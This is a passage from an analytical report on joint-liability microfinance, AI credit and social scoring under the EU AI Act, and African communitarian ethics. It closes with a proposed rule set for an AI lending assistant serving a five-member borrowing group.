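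A bank that wants to predict losses has good reason to use the higher figure, and the bakery chose to sign the guarantee. But the score still belongs to the bakery alone. If the bank refuses it a loan, the builder's trouble has harmed the bakery even before he defaults. The refusal may also leave the bakery less able to honour its guarantee, which harms other companies in the network. The bank can't tell from a score for each company whether it would do better to help the builder.

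Another proposal would score a person's social ties directly. FinDev Gateway's April 2025 article *Using AI to Bring Social Capital Into Credit Decisions* suggests that microfinance lenders use call logs, social media activity and membership of online groups. Local agents could also report whether an applicant belongs to a respected association or is a village elder. An AI model would then estimate how actively the applicant takes part in community life. This approach might help people who have neither property nor a credit history.

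The article acknowledges that people without smartphones may be active in their community but leave no digital trace. Men's networks also tend to be wider and more influential than women's, so the article recommends giving extra weight to women's ties with family and close neighbours. It treats informed consent as essential, but a call log contains information about both people on each call, and the applicant can consent only for herself.

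A full call log is also hard to interpret. Viki, the Paraguayan shopkeeper, was always visiting friends from house to house, and many of her neighbours owed her money. A model might have given her a high score for social capital, but Schuster thinks the density of these obligations made her business fail.

FinDev Gateway also suggests that lenders could bring together applicants who lack social capital and offer them group loans. In Besley and Coate's model, joint liability works worst for these borrowers. Social ties can form later, as they did among the women in Kolkata, but those women were not liable for one another while those ties formed.

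### Natural persons, groups and households in law

The European Union's AI Act uses different units for credit scoring and social scoring. It classifies as high-risk the AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons (human beings, not companies). A recital explains that these scores affect people's access to money, housing, electricity and telephone service, and may lead to discrimination "between persons or groups". So the Act mentions groups as possible victims of discrimination, but not as borrowers. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also refer to the creditworthiness of natural persons.

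The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is broader. It covers the evaluation of "natural persons or groups of persons" by their social behaviour or personal characteristics over time, according to the article quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. According to *Recital 31*, such scores may lead to unfavourable treatment of people or whole groups in contexts unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban also covers treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

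Whether the credit rules cover the five neighbours may depend on how the lender scores them. If it scored each woman and combined the results, it would clearly be assessing natural persons. If it gave the group a single score, as Kurniawan and colleagues' model in effect does, it is less certain that the rules would apply. Each member is a natural person who owes the debt, which is a good reason to apply them. But the lawmakers included groups in the ban on social scoring and left them out of the credit provision. A savings club with its own legal personality that borrowed in its own name would probably fall outside the rules, although its members might bear the loss.

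The ban would not stop a lender from considering whether the group had repaid its loans. It is less clear whether the ban allows a score based on call logs and club memberships, because people don't usually call their friends to qualify for credit. The hardest case would be a lender that used an AI score to charge all five members more because one of them gambled. Whether this was out of proportion to "their" behaviour would depend on whether her gambling counted as the group's conduct, and the ban has no rule for deciding that.

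Only part of this law applies in December 2026. The ban on social scoring took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The duties for high-risk credit-scoring systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that would enforce the rules. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that this amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties by 16 months. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

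Some people in the industry seem to have missed the postponement. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs an association of Kenyan digital lenders, wrote in September 2026 that the European duties had begun in August. His allAfrica article, *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026), calls for Kenyan rules on AI scoring. The country's 256 licensed digital lenders have made 8.37 million loans. Mutiso wants every borrower to get reasons for an automated refusal, a way to correct her data, and human review on request.

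He also wants borrowers to be able to take their repayment history to another lender, because it is "the borrower's asset, not the lender's". That is simple enough for an individual loan, but suppose one of the five neighbours leaves after the group has repaid its 600. The repayment record is partly hers, but it also shows her partners' payments and perhaps that one of them was ill. A right designed for individual borrowers doesn't settle whether she may take that record with her.

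Indian law has used the household as a unit. Under rules that took effect in April 2022, the Reserve Bank of India defined a microfinance loan as a loan without collateral to a household earning up to 300,000 rupees a year. The rules defined a household as a husband, a wife and their unmarried children, and capped its monthly repayments on all loans at half its monthly income. Later directions may have changed these rules.

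If a couple earns 20,000 rupees a month and the husband already repays 9,000, his wife can take on repayments of only 1,000, even when he borrowed without telling her and she isn't liable for his debt. The limit protects the family from borrowing too much, but it also makes her access to credit depend on his borrowing. A mother-in-law who shares their kitchen and income would not count as part of the household, so the legal unit can differ from what its members consider their family.

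Credit scoring based on one person's phone can overlook the household. One woman Ramesh and colleagues interviewed borrowed through her husband's phone because she suspected the app would offer him more, and she advised a friend to do the same. The lender would presumably have recorded him as the borrower, regardless of who spent or repaid the money.

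## Communal standards and the protection of members

Suppose the five neighbours say, sincerely and after discussion, that a member's debt is the group's debt. According to the second premise of the argument against the usual methods, an AI system helping manage their loans should represent that view, which may mean acting on the group's decisions. The best argument for this comes from African communitarian philosophy, though philosophers in that tradition disagree about how much authority a community has over its members.

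### Persons and communities

Many African languages have a word like *ubuntu*, which roughly means humanness and often appears in the maxim that a person is a person through other persons. In 1984, the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued from similar ideas that, in African thought, a community makes someone a person. In his view, a newborn is human but becomes a person only by taking on obligations to others, and personhood is "something at which individuals could fail".

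If Menkiti is right, a borrower's standing as a person depends partly on what she does for others. We couldn't describe her interests first and then ask which duties she could reasonably accept, because she needs those duties to become a person.

Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, agrees that people depend on a community for their values and goals, but thinks Menkiti exaggerates. Menkiti's evidence includes the English habit of calling a baby "it". In Akan, a Ghanaian language, the same pronoun covers babies, old men and dogs, so the English habit is weak evidence about African thought. Menkiti also notes that communities mourn a child with less ceremony than an older person. Gyekye replies that the Akan hold back because they believe too much grief could make the mother infertile. When the Akan say that a cruel man "is not a person", they are condemning his conduct,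 and he is still a person even if he loses his neighbours' respect.

Gyekye also argues that people have capacities to reason and to tell right from wrong, which a community nurtures but does not create. Members can use these capacities to question or even reject a shared practice, which is how communal values change. His moderate communitarianism therefore includes individual rights, such as those to property and free speech. But duties come first, and a community may occasionally override a right to protect the common good. He doesn't say how serious the threat must be, so a developer would have to decide that.

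Gyekye's view of duties fits the case of the five neighbours better. He thinks we can owe someone help even if she has no right to demand it. The other four may therefore have a duty to pay 30 each for their sick partner, though neither she nor the lender is entitled to the money. Joint liability turns this duty into a debt that the lender can collect, which Gyekye's argument does not justify.

### Harmony and shared blame

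In *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy*, Metz (2017) proposes that an act is right insofar as it promotes shared identity among people, grounded on good-will. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we", accept one another as members and work together towards common ends. Good-will means wanting others to do well and acting for their sake.

Shared identity and good-will can each exist without the other. The members of the party that enforced apartheid shared an identity, but outsiders surely had no duty to promote it. Two strangers in separate rooms who keep pressing buttons that benefit each other have good-will without any sense of "we". Metz thinks that good-will matters more, and that the best relationships have both.

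A lender can easily create shared identity without good-will. Five women who owe a joint debt have a common goal and must work together, but they may cover for one another only because they fear losing their next loans. Metz also suggests that people should not use division or ill-will to produce harmony, even when it would work. Even a group with a good repayment record would break that rule if it humiliated a defaulter to keep the other members loyal.

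Metz offers his principle as the best account of some moral judgements that he thinks are more common in sub-Saharan Africa than in the West, such as a preference for consensus over majority rule. He doesn't claim that the principle is true. Metz argues elsewhere that an ubuntu-based theory can support human rights, but Oyowe finds the theory inadequate. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz derives people's moral status from properties that give them value, although Metz rejects this kind of metaphysical grounding. Regardless of who is right, both Gyekye and Metz limit what a group may do to its members.

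Metz (2024), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Responsibility*, also gives the most direct defence of making relatives answer for one another. He offers three reasons why an offender's family might owe part of the compensation. The family may have benefited from the offence when it knew, or should have known, about it. Older relatives may have failed in their duty to guide the offender. Or the family may identify so closely with him that his wrong is partly theirs to put right. Metz illustrates the last reason with a case in which Lesotho citizens living in South Africa appeared to have committed a mass rape, and Lesotho's prime minister apologised to South Africa and offered to pay for the trial.

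These reasons are weaker for the partners of the woman who gambled. They gained nothing from her gambling, and they had agreed to share a debt, not to take charge of her character. If they have borrowed together for years and call the debt "ours", the third reason may apply, but it would also apply to a close friend who never signed the contract. So it supports asking people close to her for help, but it gives no reason to charge exactly four of them 30 each. Metz says only that the reasons merit serious consideration, and the African practices he describes usually hold the family less responsible than the offender.

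His account is more useful for deciding what the gambler owes her partners. He argues that an offender should improve the victim's life in a way the victim accepts, which need not mean returning what was lost. If the gambler has no money, she could look after a partner's shop for a week, though a lender's records would not show that she had made amends.

### Ubuntu and care in AI ethics

The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) introduces a paper in which Sabelo Mhlambi argues that the harms of automated decisions are, in essence, violations of ubuntu's relational idea of a person. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that Mhlambi wants this idea to replace the belief that rationality makes someone a person. On this view, a credit score that wrongly excludes a woman also harms her relations with the people who depend on her.

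Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic injustice* (2021) argues that designers should start from the people whom a system is most likely to harm, and try to understand their situation before predicting their behavior. Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, ask whether her work is compatible with analytic theories of holding people responsible for breaking the norms of a relationship. Those theories resemble relational accountability, but they take the norms as given, while under Birhane's approach one would also ask whom the norms harm.

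Other researchers start from the ethics of care, which judges conduct by how well it meets the needs of people who depend on one another. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents six principles, including attentiveness and responsiveness, to complement existing alignment methods. Audrey Tang and Caroline Green, who lead the work, draw on the care theorist Joan Tronto. An attentive lending assistant might ask a borrower why she missed a payment, and a responsive one might change her schedule after learning that she was sick. Neither principle determines whether her partners must pay for her. Care for her is a reason to ask them, but they need care too, so the assistant also has a reason not to ask too much. *Alignment Is Not Enough* has the same difficulty. It makes the relationship the unit of ethics, but the borrower has separate relationships with the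 lender and each partner, and these may require different things.

*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) observes that proposals to base AI ethics on African relational ideas are becoming more common, and often mix those ideas with terms from international debates. Critics say many proposals are too vague to use. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, argues that ubuntu means different things to different people, and that it is unclear how a developer would build "a person is a person through others" into a product. Of the five national AI strategies Yilma examined, only Benin's reflected values associated with ubuntu, and only indirectly.

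Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a common pattern in which authors list the problems of AI, introduce ubuntu as the alternative and then merely affirm care and solidarity. Taylor, O'Dell and Murphy (2023) come close to this pattern in *Human-centric AI*. They discuss an American algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used patients' past healthcare spending to estimate how ill they were. They argue that an ubuntu framework would help because it would include the people affected. But any competent consultation might have caught the mistake, even without ubuntu.

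Odero, Nderitu and Samuel (2024), in *The Ubuntu Way*, write that a person's decision to take part in health research would sometimes need the blessing of the community or its representatives. Van Norren (2022), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, concludes that ubuntu favours openness among members over individual privacy, but also calls for stronger protection of the group's privacy.

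Both proposals would change how a system works in ways that could hurt a member. A woman who needs her community's blessing may not get it, and openness within the group may expose an illness she wants to hide. Afrika Techno Policy also describes feminist work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who warn that patriarchal readings of ubuntu can reproduce marginalisation. Ndima writes in *The anatomy of African jurisprudence* that senior men held virtually all leadership positions in traditional African societies, including as heads of families. An AI system that consults "the community" may therefore be consulting its older men.

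### Harm inside borrowing groups

Normative individualism, the view that only individuals matter morally in the end, gives a more general reason for caution. It allows group responsibility, since sharing debts may be good for every member. But if the arrangement is bad for one member, a normative individualist will not accept "this is how we do things" as a sufficient answer to that member's complaint.

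Lamia Karim's *Microfinance and Its Discontents* (2011), based on fieldwork in rural Bangladesh in the late 1990s, describes how lenders to women's groups relied on what Karim calls an economy of shame. A family's honour depended on the conduct of its women, so a public scene over a missed instalment disgraced the whole household. When a woman defaulted, other members of her group sometimes took her cooking pots or livestock. In the worst cases, they pulled down her house and sold the materials.

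An ethnography can't show how common this was, but in Karim's account the women acted under pressure from loan officers, who held them responsible for the missing money. As with the committees in Paraguay, an outsider could mistake the lender's practice for a local custom. An AI system that adopted it would be enforcing the lender's collection policy as if it were the village's own standard.

Other people suffer because no group will accept them. In Ghatak's model, safe borrowers choose safe partners, and a widow with no land or savings looks like a bad risk to a cautious neighbour. Syed Hashemi's *Those Left Behind* (1997) found that many of the poorest women in the Bangladeshi villages he studied stayed out of lending programmes because they feared debts they couldn't repay, and that groups had turned others away. When Grameen Bank began lending to beggars in 2002, it did not require them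 to join a group. Members' consent to shared liability doesn't answer this objection, because the excluded women were never members.

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had the largest crisis. Microfinance companies had expanded there quickly, many lending to joint-liability groups, and some households owed money to several companies at once. In 2010 newspapers and officials linked dozens of suicides to harassment over these debts, although the reasons for any particular suicide are hard to establish. That October the state government restricted how the companies could lend and collect, and politicians encouraged borrowers not to pay. Repayment fell from nearly all of what was due to roughly a tenth.

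This comes close to testing what borrowers pay when nobody can punish them for defaulting. Most stopped paying, which suggests that a sense of duty had not been their main reason for repaying. However, many may have thought the lenders had forfeited their claim by behaving badly. Others may have stopped because their neighbours had, or because they no longer expected another loan.

The end of group lending also hurt some people. In *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (2021), Emily Breza and Cynthia Kinnan found that wages and household consumption fell in districts outside Andhra Pradesh whose lenders lost money in the crisis and had to lend less.

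Defenders of group lending can also argue that individual lending can be coercive. Most of XacBank's individual loans in Mongolia required collateral, which gave the bank the right to seize borrowers' belongings if they didn't repay. Indian loan apps lent to individuals and harassed people in the borrowers' contact lists. In a group, a partner who quietly covers a sick woman's instalment may spare her a visit from the loan officer. Borrowers usually have to choose between these kinds of pressure, or between either of them and a moneylender. The evidence from Bangladesh and Andhra Pradesh therefore supports limits on what groups and lenders may do to collect a debt, but it is not enough to show that individual liability is kinder.

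### Whether a borrower can leave

Political philosophers have debated a similar problem with cultural and religious minorities, whose rights against the state can leave some of their members worse off. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), Susan Moller Okin argues that many cultures control women mainly at home, where outsiders don't see it, and that a group's negotiators tend to be its older men. She wanted the negotiators to include women, especially younger ones.

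Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, from internal restrictions, which a group uses to stop its members from dissenting. He supports many external protections and objects to internal restrictions. Requiring a lender to accept the neighbours' decision that illness excuses a default is an external protection, while forbidding a member to contradict the group's leader when speaking to the lender is an internal restriction.

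Kymlicka is wary of outsiders who try to force liberal rules on a national minority. That worry is less relevant here, because a lender that declined to enforce a group's ban on dissent would only be refusing to let the group use the lender's software against a member, not imposing anything on the village.

Chandran Kukathas would interfere with groups much less. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argues that a community's authority rests on its members' acquiescence, so their most important right is the freedom to leave. In his later work he accepts that leaving may be difficult but denies that the difficulty makes people unfree. Okin replied in 2002 that girls who receive little schooling, marry early and learn to defer to men may have no realistic way to leave.

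A borrowing group is easier to leave than a religion, but a member may still need it badly. Suppose one of the neighbours expects her next group loan to be worth 50 to her, and would forfeit 24 in the common fund if she left. Leaving then costs her 74, so the group can impose up to 74 in unfair burdens before she would be better off leaving. If she could take her savings with her and get an individual loan worth 40, leaving would cost her only 10. The right to leave protects her much better in the second case, and the lender controls most of the difference.

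Kymlicka discusses a Canadian case in which a Hutterite colony, which holds all its property in common, expelled two lifelong members for changing their religion. They asked for a share of what they had helped to build, and the Supreme Court refused in 1970. A borrower with 24 saved in a group's fund is in a similar position, with much less at stake.

### A specification with two units

The following rules for the five neighbours were written for this report and do not come from the literature. They let the group decide some questions and reserve others for each member.

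| Matter | Rule | Moral unit |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A woman joins only if she and every existing member agree. The lender may not add members or merge groups. | Both |
| Consent | Each woman hears the terms alone and may choose an individual loan instead. | Individual |
| Shortfalls | Those who can pay divide the missing amount equally. | Group |
| Cap | Nobody owes more than 30 for others on any one loan. The lender bears the rest. | Individual |
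| Excuses | The group decides which reasons to accept and tells the lender its decision. | Group |
| Spokesperson | The leader reports a decision, but it takes effect only after the assistant has asked each member about it privately. | Both |
| Appeal | A member may take a complaint to a panel independent of the lender and her group. | Individual |
| Exit | A member who has paid what she owes may leave with her savings and her own repayment record. | Individual |

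Under the consent rule, the group's approval can add to a woman's own consent but never replace it. The option of an individual loan matters because a woman who can borrow only through a group has little chance to refuse the group's terms.

When the group excuses a sick partner, she owes the others nothing and the lender does not record her as a defaulter. When it refuses to excuse a gambler, the others still pay the lender up to the cap, but she owes them the money or other amends they accept. The lender learns the decision but not the medical details, which follows Van Norren's idea of openness inside a group and privacy towards outsiders.

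The group's decision about an excuse is final only when members cover the whole shortfall. If two women fall ill, the other three pay 30 each and the lender loses 150. In such cases the lender may ask the panel to check the excuse, because the group would be tempted to be generous at the lender's expense.

The cap exists to protect members, but it can also help the lender. Suppose each woman has a one-in-ten chance of being unable to pay, independently of the others, and those who can pay would pay up to 160 to avoid default. Under ordinary joint liability, two failures raise the bill to 200 each, so everyone defaults and the lender loses 600. The lender's average loss is about 49 per group. If the cap lets each woman stay in good standing by paying 150, two failures cost the lender only 150, and its average loss falls to about 14. With individual loans and no help between neighbours, the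 average loss would be 60. Whether the cap helps the lender depends on how much borrowers would pay to avoid default. If they would pay 200 each, the lender would lose only about 5 on average without the cap.

The appeal panel could have three members, one of them a borrower from another group. Taylor and colleagues describe a precedent in American anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s, where the law reserved at least a third of the seats on local boards for the community. The panel would hear complaints that a group had ignored its procedure, invented facts or exceeded the cap. It would also hear complaints of shaming or seizure, which the rules forbid for both the group and the lender. A member could not appeal merely because she had lost a fair vote, since the group would then have no authority over excuses.

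If one woman leaves and nobody replaces her, a single failure would cost the remaining three 40 each instead of 30 without the cap. The cap keeps their share at 30, so the lender loses 30. Leaving is also more attractive to safe borrowers than to risky ones, so if a lender offers good individual loans, its groups may slowly lose their strongest members.

### When the leader hides an objection

Suppose the gambler is a cousin of the group's leader. The leader tells the lender's AI assistant that the group met, agreed that her cousin had been ill, and decided to pay 30 each. She leaves out that one member, Esther, objected that there was no illness.

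A system that followed the group's decision would charge Esther 30 and record the cousin as excused, and it would seem to respect the community. Under the two-unit rules, the assistant asks each member privately, and Esther tells it that she disagreed. The assistant cannot reliably tell who is right about the illness, so it collects the 120 that each of the four owes for herself, puts the extra payments on hold and refers the case to the panel. The panel tells the group to meet again and hear Esther.

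The second meeting may still go against Esther, because the others may admit that the cousin gambled but forgive her anyway so that her children don't suffer. Esther must then pay the 30, since she agreed to let the group decide about excuses. A strict normative individualist might think this unfair to Esther. Menkiti might question why she needed a panel to get a hearing from her own neighbours.

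It seems better to require the leader to declare the relationship and let someone else report the result than to bar relatives from such decisions, which might leave nobody to decide in a small village. The group could also try to reach consensus before voting, as Metz says many African communities do. Mhlambi accepts, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A*, that a process seeking fairness and consensus will always be slow. That is reasonable when people are designing a system, but Esther's payment may be due on Friday, so the rules hold the extra money while the group talks.

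The case is harder when Esther is afraid to speak. If the panel reopens a decision only when somebody complains, the leader will know that somebody did, and in a group of five she can probably guess who. The panel could hide complaints by also reopening some decisions at random. Suppose one decision in ten has a secret objector who complains, and the panel reopens all of those decisions and a fifth of the others. Then only about 36 percent of reopened cases involve a complaint, so Esther can plausibly deny having made one.

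Even this will not help if she tells the assistant that she agreed. She may say so because she rents her field from the leader's husband, and no rule about loans can protect her from losing it. The cap still limits her loss to 30 on each loan. If the same thing happens every time, she pays 150 for every 100 she borrows, and her best protection is to repay what she owes, withdraw her savings and borrow alone. She can do that only if the lender still offers individual loans that she can afford.
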